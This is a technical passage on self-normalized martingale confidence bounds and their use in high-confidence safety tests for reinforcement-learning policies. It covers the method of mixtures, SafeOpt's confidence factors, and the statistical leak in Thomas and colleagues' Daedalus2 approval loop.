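When the variance is unknown, introductory statistics estimates it from the data and uses the estimate to set the width of the confidence interval. A *self-normalized bound* does the same for martingales. It limits the sum $S_n$ relative to a measure of the sum's own accumulated variation, while Freedman's inequality uses a number that the operator fixed beforehand. (Weighted importance sampling, an estimator, is also called self-normalized.) In an approval loop, earlier test results decide which policies run, and those policies determine how much the later data vary. The same data therefore affect both the sum and the threshold, which is a drawback even when the operator fixes the sample size in advance.

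### Repeated testing at a fixed sample size

Suppose a sampler collects exactly ten batches. At first, each batch adds a standard normal random term to $S$ and 1 to the accumulated variation $V$. As soon as $|S| \ge 1.96\sqrt{V}$, the usual criterion for significance at the 5 percent level, the sampler switches to a quiet mode in which the terms are practically zero. After the tenth batch, an operator applies this criterion once.

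$S$ and $V$ do not change in quiet mode, so the final test gives a false alarm in every run where the criterion held after any of the ten batches. The error rate is that of ten tests on accumulating data, even though the operator tested only once and nobody stopped early.

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated false alarm rates for repeated tests in clinical trials, covering binomial, normal and exponential observations. With normal data and a nominal level of 5 percent, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8 percent for two tests, 14 percent for five, 19 percent for ten and 32 percent for fifty. It approaches 100 percent as the number of tests grows, so no fixed multiple of $\sqrt V$ is safe for every sample size. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a correction for ten tests, in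 which a level of 1.07 percent for each test keeps the overall rate at 5 percent. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.55.

An approval loop can unintentionally make the observed variation nearly stop growing. Suppose the candidate always takes action A, which earns a reward of 1 half the time. Under a behavior policy that takes A once in 20 trajectories, the weighted return is 20 with probability 0.025 and zero otherwise, so its variance is 9.75. If A looks good in the log by chance, the loop may approve a policy that almost always takes A. The weights then fall to about 1 and the variance to about 0.25, so 39 new trajectories add as much variation as one old trajectory did. If A looks bad, the old policy keeps running and the sum $S$ has more chances to rise. Later data pull the average toward the true value, but a radius proportional to $\sqrt{V}/n$ shrinks almost as fast as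 the error $S/n$.

Freedman's inequality avoids this problem because its threshold depends on a limit $v$ on the variation that is set in advance, so the threshold does not fall when the observed variation is small. A bound that scales with the observed variation must be wider to allow for choosing a favorable moment.

### The method of mixtures

Hoeffding's and Freedman's bounds need a constant $\lambda$ fixed in advance, but the best choice depends on the variation at the end of the test. Around 1970, Herbert Robbins and his co-authors solved this by averaging over all values of $\lambda$. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) traces this *method of mixtures* to a 1970 paper by Robbins and David Siegmund on the probability that Brownian motion crosses a boundary.

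From here on, let $V_n$ be any running measure of variation for which

$$L_n(\lambda) = \exp\Big(\lambda S_n - \frac{\lambda^2}{2}V_n\Big)$$

is a supermartingale for every $\lambda$. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, as long as the weights in the average do not depend on the data. For the weights, take a normal distribution of $\lambda$ with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda_0$. The constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ is a setting of the method that the operator picks before the first trajectory, whereas $\lambda$ is the variable of integration and disappears from the result:

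$$\int L_n(\lambda)\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_0}{2\pi}}\;e^{-\lambda_0\lambda^2/2}\,d\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_0}{V_n+\lambda_0}}\;\exp\Big(\frac{S_n^2}{2(V_n+\lambda_0)}\Big).$$

The integral is a standard one, because the exponent is quadratic in $\lambda$. At $n=0$ the right side equals 1, so by Ville's inequality it stays below $1/\delta$ at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Solving for $S_n$, and replacing $S_n$ with $S_n/\sigma$ for noise of scale $\sigma$, gives

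$$|S_n| \le \sigma\sqrt{(V_n+\lambda_0)\,\ln\frac{V_n+\lambda_0}{\lambda_0\,\delta^2}} \qquad \text{for all } n.$$

The variation $V_n$ may now depend on the data. A sampler gains no advantage by stopping $V_n$ from growing, because the bound already holds simultaneously at every step of the run, including the step most favorable to the sampler.

If $\lambda_0$ suits the data, the mixture bound is moderately wider than a two-sided bound for one sample size and a known $V$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1$, the latter is $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)\,V} \approx 2.72\sqrt V$. The mixture bound is $3.03\sqrt V$ in the best case, when $V$ is eight times $\lambda_0$, and the operator then needs about 25 percent more trajectories for the same precision. The factor rises only to 3.56 if $V$ is 800 times $\lambda_0$, but to 9.05 if $V$ is 8 percent of $\lambda_0$. Choosing $\lambda_0$ too small is therefore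 better than choosing it too large.

This also repairs Hoeffding's formula for weighted returns whose maximum $b_i$ changes with each approval. Hoeffding's correction for trajectory $i$ is $\lambda^2 b_i^2/8$, so $V_n = \sum b_i^2/4$ qualifies, and the operator may add up the squared ranges as they occur. The gambler who multiplies her stake by 20 after each failed series can no longer push her error rate above $\delta$. In the earlier example of 2000 trajectories with maximum weights between 1 and 20, setting $\lambda_0 = 500$ and $\delta = 0.05$ gives a radius between 1.24 and 1.5 times the one from the unjustified formula. With nine separate budgets, the radius could be up to 1.9 times the one from that formula.

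Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues study a sampler that switches measurement on and off according to earlier results, much like the one with a quiet mode. Here $V_n$ is the number $N$ of terms it has measured. Suppose it measures 100 terms in 10,000 rounds, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Applying Azuma's inequality at every possible count and dividing $\delta$ among the counts limits the sum to about 51. Their mixture bound gives about 34 and does not depend on the number of rounds. They also mention peeling, which handles the sample's growth in stages and replaces the logarithm of the number of rounds with an iterated logarithm. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

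### Using the observed squares

Ranges are observable but can be much larger than the typical variation. The sum of the squared differences, $[S]_n = \sum D_i^2$, reflects the actual variation more closely. Victor de la Peña showed in 1999 that it can serve as $V_n$ if each difference is symmetric around zero given the history. A symmetric $D$ has the same distribution as $-D$, so the mean of $e^{\lambda D - \lambda^2D^2/2}$ equals the mean of $\cosh(\lambda D)\,e^{-\lambda^2D^2/2}$, which is at most 1 because $\cosh u \le e^{u^2/2}$. The proof needs no limit on the size of the differences, but it does need symmetry, and weighted returns are far from symmetric.

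Bercu and Touati (2007), in *Exponential inequalities for self-normalized martingales with applications*, removed the symmetry condition in two ways. If the operator adds the sum of the conditional variances, $\langle S\rangle_n$, to the observed squares, then for every martingale with finite variances

$$P\big(|S_n| \ge t \ \text{ and } \ [S]_n + \langle S\rangle_n \le v\big) \le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2v}\Big).$$

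*New insights on concentration inequalities for self-normalized martingales* (2018) improves the exponent to $8t^2/(9v)$, which shortens the radius by a quarter. But the conditional variances remain unknown, so a safety test still needs an upper bound on them.

Their other result uses the observed squares alone but covers only positive deviations. It requires the differences to be *heavy on left*, meaning that truncating them at $\pm a$ never gives a positive mean, for any $a > 0$. Bercu and Touati point out that most positive random variables, including exponential and log-normal ones, have this property after their mean is subtracted. So does a weighted return that is usually zero and occasionally 20. But a weight of 1 with a reward that is 1 in nine cases out of ten and otherwise zero gives the opposite skew, so the property can fail after a policy close to the candidate is approved.

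A lower limit on the differences is easier to guarantee. *Bernstein type inequalities for self-normalized martingales with applications* (2018) treats this case. One such inequality starts from the fact that, for $x \ge -1$ and $0 \le \lambda < 1$,

$$\exp\big(\lambda x - \psi(\lambda)x^2\big) \le 1 + \lambda x, \qquad \psi(\lambda) = -\ln(1-\lambda) - \lambda.$$

It holds because $(\ln(1+u)-u)/u^2$ increases with $u$ and $\lambda x$ is at least $-\lambda$. If every difference is at least $-M$, one sets $x = D_i/M$ and takes conditional means. With $\psi(\lambda) \le \lambda^2/(2(1-\lambda))$ and Ville's inequality, this leads to

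$$P\big(S_n \ge t \ \text{ and } \ [S]_n \le v \ \text{ for some } n\big) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2(v+Mt)}\Big).$$

The formula resembles Freedman's, but it uses the observed squared differences, and $M$ limits how far a difference can fall below zero. A weighted return is never more than 1 below its mean, so a performance test can use $M=1$ however large the weights get. A single huge weight that raises the average also raises $[S]_n$ above the limit $v$, so the test does not approve the policy. Computing $[S]_n$ requires the unknown value $v(\pi)$, but the operator can try every value below the performance limit and approve the policy only if the data rule out all of them.

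A test of harm has to apply the inequality to $-D_i$, so $M$ becomes the maximum weight. For the earlier candidate that differs from the behavior policy in one situation out of 200, $M$ is therefore 200, but most logs of 2000 trajectories contain no weight that large. In those logs, each observed square is at most 1, so $[S]_n$ stays within a limit of $v = 2000$.

| Bound, at an error probability of 0.05 | Variation it uses | Radius |
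|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on reward | known variance, at most 2 per trajectory | 0.226 |
| Lower bound on reward | observed squares, total at most 2000 | 0.056 |
| Upper bound on harm | known mean square, at most 2 per trajectory | 0.077 |
| Upper bound on harm | observed squares, total at most 2000 | 0.604 |

If the candidate always does harm in the rare situation and never elsewhere, its true harm rate is 0.005. Yet in 95 percent of logs the weighted harm is zero throughout. No formula that uses only the recorded harm can distinguish this candidate from a harmless one on such a log. The radius in the last row is large only because it allows for a weight that has not yet occurred.

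### From one sum to a regression

Importance sampling treats each candidate separately. If similar settings of a system give similar results, a regression can use measurements at some settings to predict results at others. These measurements are often dependent too, because earlier outcomes determine what the system measures next.

Bercu and Touati give the example of a process in which each value is $\theta$ times the previous one plus independent normal noise. If the starting value is normal with variance at least that of the noise, then for $x$ below 1/2, the probability that the least-squares estimate of $\theta$ from $n$ observations is off by $x$ or more is at most $2\exp(-nx^2/(2+4x))$. With 1000 observations and $x = 0.1$, this bound is about 3 percent, and it holds whether the process settles down or grows without limit.

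Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues extended the method of mixtures to several unknowns. Describe the setting measured in round $k$ by a vector $x_k$ with $d$ entries, which the sampler may choose on the basis of the history. The result is $y_k = \theta^\top x_k + \eta_k$, where $\theta$ is unknown and $\eta_k$ is noise. The noise must be *sub-Gaussian* with scale $\sigma$ given the history, meaning that the mean of $e^{\lambda\eta_k}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. Define

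$$S_n = \sum_{k=1}^n \eta_k x_k, \qquad \bar V_n = \lambda_0 I + \sum_{k=1}^n x_kx_k^\top,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S_n^\top \bar V_n^{-1} S_n \le 2\sigma^2\ln\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\det \bar V_n}{\det(\lambda_0 I)}}\Big) \qquad \text{for all } n.$$

The left side is the squared length of the noise sum after scaling by the information collected, so noise counts for less in directions that the sampler has measured often. The factor $\sigma^2$ is the scale of the noise, and $1/\delta$ accounts for the permitted error probability. The ratio of determinants compares the information at time $n$ with the starting value $\lambda_0I$. It multiplies the growth in all $d$ independent directions, so it grows with the number of unknowns. The proof replaces the number $\lambda$ with a vector drawn from a normal distribution. For $d=1$ and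 $x_k=1$, this is the scalar bound.

If no $x_k$ is longer than $\ell$, the right side is at most $\sigma^2\big(d\ln(1+n\ell^2/(d\lambda_0)) + 2\ln(1/\delta)\big)$. The determinant accounts both for repeated looks at the data and for directions that depend on earlier results. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses Markov's inequality to prove the bound for a single fixed $n$, and the determinant still appears. In 2023, Tor Lattimore proved for a continuous-time version of the problem that the bound cannot be improved in general when the design is adaptive.

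The estimate that belongs to this bound is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda_0$ on large coefficients. For every setting $x$ at once, its prediction differs from the truth by at most

$$\sqrt{x^\top\bar V_n^{-1}x}\;\Big(\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\Big(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\det\bar V_n/\det(\lambda_0 I)}\Big)} + \sqrt{\lambda_0}\,\|\theta\|\Big).$$

The last term covers the bias from the penalty and requires a limit on the size of $\theta$. For two unrelated settings, one with 900 measurements and the other with 100, with $\lambda_0 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the determinant ratio is $901 \cdot 101$ and the factor multiplying $\sigma$ is about 4.17. Without the bias term, the radius is $0.14\sigma$ for the first setting and $0.42\sigma$ for the second, whatever rule the sampler used to divide its measurements between them.

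### Safe exploration and SafeOpt

A bound that holds for all settings at all times lets a system extend its own permissions. Yanan Sui and colleagues used this in 2015 for SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system while avoiding settings whose true value $f(x)$ is below a safety threshold $h$. One can think of a robot controller or the parameters of a medical stimulator. SafeOpt starts with a few settings known to be safe. It also needs a number $L$ that limits how fast $f$ changes with the distance between settings. Each round has four steps:

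1. Compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on $f(x)$ for every setting $x$ from all measurements so far.
2. Declare a new setting safe if some setting already declared safe has a lower bound of at least $h$ plus $L$ times the distance between the two.
3. Among the safe settings, find those that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set.
4. Measure the one with the widest confidence interval.

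This is an approval loop in which each approval determines where the next data may come from. It needs no importance weights, because the assumed smoothness of $f$ relates its values at different settings. It also does not divide the error probability among the approvals, because every approval is correct if the confidence bounds hold at all settings throughout the run. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to handle several safety constraints at once when tuning robots.

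SafeOpt predicts $f$ by Gaussian process regression. This method uses a *kernel*, a function that specifies how similar the results at two settings should be, to compute a prediction $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $s_t(x)$ for each setting $x$. The confidence interval is $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t s_t(x)$, so safety depends on the width factor $\beta_t$.

Gaussian process regression amounts to ridge regression on a list of features that may be infinitely long, so a bound that grows with $d$ is useless. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all settings and all rounds,

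$$|\mu_{t-1}(x) - f(x)| \le \Big(B + \sigma\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}\Big)\,s_{t-1}(x).$$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of $f$, which measures how rough $f$ is relative to the kernel. The *maximum information gain* $\gamma_{t-1}$, which replaces the determinant, is the most information about $f$ that $t-1$ measurements could provide. It grows slowly for smooth kernels. In the proof, random functions drawn from a Gaussian process replace the random $\lambda$, and a second average over sequences of numbers covers cases where the kernel matrix is not invertible.

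The original SafeOpt used an older bound with $\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_{t-1}\ln^3(t/\delta)}$. For $B = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma_{t-1} = 10$, $t = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta_t$ is about 1,150, compared with 6.3 for Chowdhury and Gopalan's factor. An algorithm using the older bound would hardly ever certify a new setting.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a heuristic instead, usually a constant $\beta_t$ of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each. With $\beta_t = 2$, the confidence band missed the function somewhere for an average of 2,727 data sets per function, although the rate varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 runs measured at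 least one unsafe setting. No runs did so when they used a valid formula with the true norm and $\delta = 0.01$.

These failures are little evidence about the effect of dependence, because the settings measured in the first experiment were random and did not depend on earlier results. The valid factor also includes the norm, so it exceeds 10 and is more than five times the heuristic factor. The heuristic therefore fails mainly because it does not account for how rough the function can be. Fiedler and colleagues confirmed the norm's importance by setting it to 2.5 in the valid formula. Unsafe runs rose to 1,338 out of 10,000, when a correct bound would allow about 100.

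They know of no way to reliably bound the norm from realistic prior knowledge. The user cannot find a suitable $\beta_t$ by trial and error either, because the errors would be unsafe measurements. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) also notes that its safety statement depends on the choice of kernel, its calibration and the assumptions about norm and noise.

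Fiedler and colleagues propose certifying settings without the statistical model. Their algorithm, LoSBO, requires a limit $E$ on the size of the noise and the limit $L$ on the rate of change. If a setting yields a measurement $y$, every setting within a distance of $(y-E-h)/L$ from it is safe. For example, if $y=3$, $E=0.5$, $h=1$ and $L=2$, the distance is 0.75. This guarantee is deterministic, so the dependence between measurements no longer matters for safety, and $\beta_t$ affects only how efficiently the algorithm explores. However, $E$ must be a true maximum, which normally distributed noise does not have, and there is no proof that LoSBO finds the best setting it could safely reach.

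### Replacing the noise scale with the variance

The regression bounds account for noise through the sub-Gaussian scale $\sigma$, which can be much larger than the standard deviation. For a harm that occurs in 1 percent of cases, the variance is 0.0099, but Hoeffding's correction for a quantity between 0 and 1 corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The confidence radius is then about five times as large as one based on the variance. Scalar tests can avoid this by using Freedman's inequality, but its counterparts for regression were weak until recently.

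Ziemann's *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (2024) proves a vector bound that depends on the actual variance and avoids the unnecessary logarithms and much larger constants of earlier attempts. The proof averages over vectors drawn uniformly from ellipsoids instead of from a normal distribution. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) covers noise with heavier tails than the sub-Gaussian condition allows. Other work from 2025 focuses on dimension-free bounds, which remain useful for kernels. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) proves such a bound by combining the method of mixtures with truncation.

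*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) replaces the limit $v$ in Freedman's inequality, which the operator has to fix before the test, with a running upper bound on the variance that only needs to be predictable. In a test with importance weights, the largest weight possible under the current behavior policy is such a bound. If that weight is 20, an observation adds 20 to the variation, compared with $20^2/4 = 100$ when the mixture bound uses ranges. Approvals may change the behavior policy, and the variance bound then changes with it.

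When even a predictable limit is too loose, an *empirical Bernstein* bound estimates the variance from the data. *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (2025) proves what it describes as the first dimension-free bound of this type for self-normalized vectors. The bound uses each observation's distance from an average of the earlier ones, so that the center is predictable. For yes-or-no outcomes, the probability $m$ of a yes directly determines the variance, $m(1-m)$. *Self-normalised Bennett inequalities for Hilbert-valued martingales* (2026) uses this in logistic regression to derive confidence regions that hold at all sample sizes, provided the user knows a limit on the size of the coefficients.

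## The first high-confidence safety tests and their repeated use, 2015 to 2020

In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published a safety test for importance-weighted data that requires neither a known variance nor a limit on the weights. That same year, they used it repeatedly in an approval loop called Daedalus. The test uses an empirical Bernstein bound whose proof assumes that trajectories are independent, which is no longer true in an approval loop after the first approval.

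### Capping the weighted returns

The underlying inequality comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent, with values between 0 and $b$, average $\bar X_n$ and sample variance $\hat V$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E[\bar X_n] \ge \bar X_n - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

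The $X_i$ may have different distributions, so the trajectories may come from several behavior policies. The proof uses Bennett's inequality, a relative of Freedman's for independent terms, to bound the error of the average in terms of the true variance, and a second inequality to show that the sample variance is rarely far below its expected value. Maurer and Pontil allow each bound to fail with probability $\delta/2$, so the formula has $\ln(2/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(1/\delta)$. According to *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024), splitting $\delta$ evenly makes the interval about 11 percent longer than necessary in large samples at $\delta = 0.05$.

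The range $b$ now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like $1/n$. For a weighted return that is 20 with probability 0.025 and otherwise zero, the radius with 2000 trajectories is typically about 0.28, about half of Hoeffding's 0.55.

Even this is not enough for long trajectories, because the largest possible weight grows exponentially with the number of steps. Thomas and colleagues demonstrate this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With 20 steps per trajectory, a weighted return could exceed a billion, but the largest of 100,000 sampled returns was about 316 and their average was 0.191. The true value must be between 0 and 1, but Maurer and Pontil's formula gave a lower bound of −129,703 and Hoeffding's gave −5,831,000.

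Thomas and colleagues therefore cap each weighted return at a threshold $c$ and use $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the $Y_i$ is also a lower bound on $v(\pi)$. The $Y_i$ lie between 0 and $c$, and the inequality becomes

$$v(\pi) \ge \bar Y_n - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat V_Y$ is the sample variance of the capped returns. A small $c$ discards much of the reward, and a large one widens the interval. On the Mountain Car data the best threshold was around 100, and the test's lower bound was 0.154.

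Thomas and colleagues use a separate twentieth of the data to choose the threshold $c$, picking the value they predict will give the highest lower bound on the rest. The theorem also allows a different threshold for each trajectory, in which case the estimate is a weighted average that gives less weight to trajectories with higher thresholds.

Capping the weighted harm makes the candidate look safer, so a test of harm should not do it. The operator can instead treat the absence of harm as the reward. If $h$ is the harm in a trajectory, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a lower bound on the mean of $1-h$ gives an upper bound on the mean of $h$. Missing coverage then makes the test conservative, because actions that no behavior policy tried reduce the estimate of harmlessness.

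This helps with the earlier candidate that always does harm in one situation out of 200, for which the observed squares gave a radius of 0.604. In a typical log of 2000 trajectories, the weighted harmlessness is 0 in the roughly ten trajectories with the rare situation and 1 in all the others. With $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound on harm is only about 0.014.

### An inapplicable theorem and a failing bound

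In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) treats the behavior policies as fixed rather than random. He concludes that the weighted returns are independent because the system samples each trajectory separately. This conclusion holds until a test result determines which policy runs next.

One of the first experiments already went beyond this assumption. Thomas and colleagues evaluated a new advertising policy in a simulator they had trained on data from a large company's website. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor. They computed a lower bound of 0.077 for the new policy from 2 million of the old policy's trajectories. Because this improvement might be too small to justify the cost of a change, they collected another 3 million trajectories and obtained a bound of 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy, added a million of its trajectories and recomputed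 the bound from all 6 million. The early results thus affected both the sample size and the behavior policy, although the candidate policy stayed the same.

Hoeffding's bound remained valid under changing behavior policies, even though the original theorem no longer applied, because a martingale proof could replace the original one. For Maurer and Pontil's bound, such a replacement works only for the first half of the proof, where Freedman's inequality can replace Bennett's. The second half compares the sample variance with a fixed expected value, but in an approval loop the later variance depends on earlier results.

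A constructed case shows that the formula can fail. Suppose action A always earns 0.5 and the candidate always takes A, so its value is 0.5. The weighted return is 1 or 0 with equal probability under a behavior policy that takes A half the time, and always 0.5 once the candidate runs. The operator fixes $n$ and the candidate in advance, but deploys the candidate as soon as the lower bound from the data so far exceeds 0.5. Deployment then has the same effect as the earlier sampler's quiet mode, so the bound after all $n$ trajectories is almost always still too high.

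The single final test thus has the error rate of repeated tests, which rises slowly as $n$ grows but eventually far exceeds $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, a rough calculation suggests the rate passes 5 percent only after several hundred thousand trajectories, even if the operator checks after every one. Later empirical Bernstein bounds for martingales remove this weakness.

Thomas and colleagues also offer two versions of the test that are approximate even for independent data. One is Student's t-test, which treats the average weighted return as normally distributed. The other is a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded returns to estimate how much the average varies. They call an algorithm that uses either version "semi-safe" because it relies on an assumption that is false but often reasonable.

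They compared the three versions on independent draws from a gamma distribution, which has a long tail of large values, as weighted returns often do. The capped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent in small samples and approached 5 percent in larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5 percent throughout. In a similar simulation with a million trials, Thomas found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5 percent.

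The long upper tail favors the t-test here because it makes lower bounds cautious, but the opposite skew can make them too high. Suppose a policy earns a return of 1 on 99 percent of trajectories and 0 on the rest, and is evaluated on 50 of its own trajectories. With probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, every return in the sample is 1. The t-test then gives a lower bound of 1, which is above the true value of 0.99, so its error rate is at least about 61 percent. Resampling has the same flaw, because every resample of those returns also contains only ones. If an approval loop uses these versions, any error from the dependence adds to this one.

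### How Daedalus finds and tests its candidates

Daedalus selects one candidate policy for each test by using the training set to predict the lower bound each policy would have on the test set. If any policies have a predicted bound above the limit, it picks the one among them with the best predicted performance. Otherwise, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound. It predicts performance with weighted importance sampling, which is biased but more precise than ordinary importance sampling. The bias does not affect the guarantee, because the final test uses separate data and unbiased importance-weighted returns.

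A search on few trajectories easily overfits, and its candidates then fail the test. Until the first approval, one version of Daedalus therefore restricts the search to mixtures of the original policy and a new one. If the new policy gets a share of one half, an action with an original probability of 0.4 must stay between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses the share by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on one part of the training set and checking the result on the rest.

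Restricting each test to one candidate limits the error rate. If the algorithm tested two unsafe policies on the same data and accepted either one that passed, its error rate could be as high as $2\delta$. A search that compares thousands of policies on the test data can raise the error rate much further. In preliminary experiments, Thomas found that choosing and testing a policy on the same data produced far too many errors.

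Daedalus empties the test set only after an approval. After a rejection, it adds the next batch and tests a new candidate on the combined set. Before the first approval, reusing test data this way is harmless for any single test, because the original policy keeps running regardless of the test data and the candidates depend only on training data.

### The leak in Daedalus2

Daedalus2 keeps the old test data even after an approval. They can then influence the candidate that they later help to test:

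1. The original policy collects a training set and a test set.
2. The test set determines whether the system approves the first candidate, and therefore which policy runs next.
3. That policy collects new training data, from which the search selects a second candidate.
4. The second candidate's test uses the old test set together with the new one.

A predictable behavior policy does not solve this problem. When old trajectory $i$ came in, its behavior policy was known, so for every fixed policy $\pi$ the weighted return $X_i(\pi)$ had mean $v(\pi)$. But the second candidate $\pi_2$ did not exist yet, and its choice depends partly on trajectory $i$. What counts is therefore

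$$E[X_i(\pi_2)] = \sum_\pi P(\pi_2 = \pi)\,E[X_i(\pi) \mid \pi_2 = \pi].$$

The condition $\pi_2 = \pi$ contains information about trajectory $i$, so the last factor may not equal $v(\pi)$. The behavior policy's probabilities still cancel, but the average now covers a selected set of outcomes.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, each of which earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The original policy chooses between them with equal probability, and the old test set contains two trajectories. The first candidate always takes A. The system approves it if its average weighted return is at least 1. This happens when A was taken and earned 1 in at least one of the two trajectories, which has probability 7/16.

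After an approval, the new data lead the search to a slight variation of the first candidate, with the same value and the same weighted returns on the old data. After a rejection, the search turns to the policy that always takes B. The second candidate's true value is thus 0.5 in both cases. Its average weighted return on the old data, however, has mean 8/7 after an approval and 2/3 after a rejection. The overall mean is

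$$\tfrac{7}{16}\cdot\tfrac{8}{7} + \tfrac{9}{16}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.875.$$

After an approval, the old data make the new candidate look good because they already made its predecessor look good. After a rejection, the two trajectories are more likely to contain rewards for B, since they contain few for A.

With more realistic sample sizes, the bias is much smaller. If the old test set has 400 trajectories and the first candidate passes half the time, the bias is about 0.023, while the radius of the test on these trajectories is about 0.16 at $\delta = 0.05$. Both shrink as the test set grows, and the ratio of bias to radius levels off at about one fifth.

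Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the leak but recommend Daedalus2. They expect the bias to be small compared with the conservatism of their bound, and consider the larger test sets worth that bias. Thomas adds that very little information from a test reaches the next candidate, since the result is only a yes or a no.

This observation leads to a guarantee. Suppose the system prepares two futures in advance, one for an approval on the first test and one for a rejection, each with its own new data and second candidate. Neither second candidate depends on the old test data, so the test of each errs with probability at most $\delta$. The actual run follows one of the two futures, so its second test errs with probability at most $2\delta$. By the $k$th test there are $2^{k-1}$ possible records of approvals and rejections, so its error probability is at most $2^{k-1}\delta$. The behavior policies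 are fixed within each imagined future, so Maurer and Pontil's theorem for independent data is enough there.

Correcting for the leak widens the radius only modestly because $\delta$ enters it through a logarithm. For the tenth test, the operator would replace 0.05 with $0.05/512$, which makes the main term of the radius 1.64 times as large. But with ten equal batches, the test set is ten times as large as a single batch, so the corrected radius is about half of what one fresh batch would give. The argument requires that test data affect the later process only through approvals and rejections. In the published version of Daedalus2, they also affect the ranking of policies, so there are more possible futures.

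The experiments provide little evidence of how harmful the leak is. Thomas and colleagues ran Daedalus2 at $\delta = 0.05$ on a small gridworld (100 runs), Mountain Car (100 runs) and a marketing simulator (10 runs). They report no unsafe approvals in the gridworld and the marketing simulator, and an error rate below 0.6 percent in Mountain Car. If 26 percent of marketing runs contained an error, ten runs in a row would still be free of errors about 5 percent of the time. The same is true of 100 gridworld runs if 3 percent contained an error. The paper does not state the denominator of the Mountain Car rate, but it must be something other than the number of runs, because a single faulty run out of 100 would be 1 percent.

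A test can err only on a candidate that performs below the limit. The limit here was the estimated performance of an original policy with plenty of room for improvement, so the search may have proposed few such candidates. The t-test and the bootstrap also had low error rates, even though they have much less of the conservatism that is supposed to offset the bias. Measuring the effect of the leak would require giving Daedalus and Daedalus2 many candidates just below the limit and comparing their error rates.

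### Error rates over many tests

The guarantee for Daedalus covers one test at a time. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of at least one unsafe approval in $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* by adding up the error probabilities of the separate tests. He left open whether the smaller value $1-(1-\delta)^k$, which holds for independent tests, is also valid when all tests use the same training set. For ten tests at $\delta = 0.05$, the two formulas give 50 percent and about 40 percent.

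The smaller value does hold if each test errs with probability at most $\delta$ given everything that happened before it. Let $e_i = 1$ if test $i$ approves an unsafe policy, and $e_i = 0$ otherwise. Conditioning on the past of the last test gives

$$E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-e_i)\Big] \ge (1-\delta)\,E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}(1-e_i)\Big] \ge \dots \ge (1-\delta)^k.$$

The left side is the probability that no test gives a wrong result. Shared training data are allowed because we can condition on them as part of the past. The condition is met if every test uses a valid bound and fresh trajectories that did not influence the candidate.

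Daedalus does not quite meet this condition, because it keeps the test data after a rejection. In a contrived case with three tests at $\delta = 0.05$, this can raise the probability of an error above $k\delta = 0.15$. The first candidate is safe, but the first test rejects it on exactly the 10 percent of data sets that would cause one of the next two tests to wrongly approve a candidate, 5 percent for each test. An error is then certain after a rejection. After an approval, the test set is new, and one of the two remaining tests errs with probability 0.1. The total probability of an error is $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.19$. Both formulas would hold if Daedalus emptied the test set after every test. The difference is unlikely to matter in practice with a bound as conservative as the capped one.

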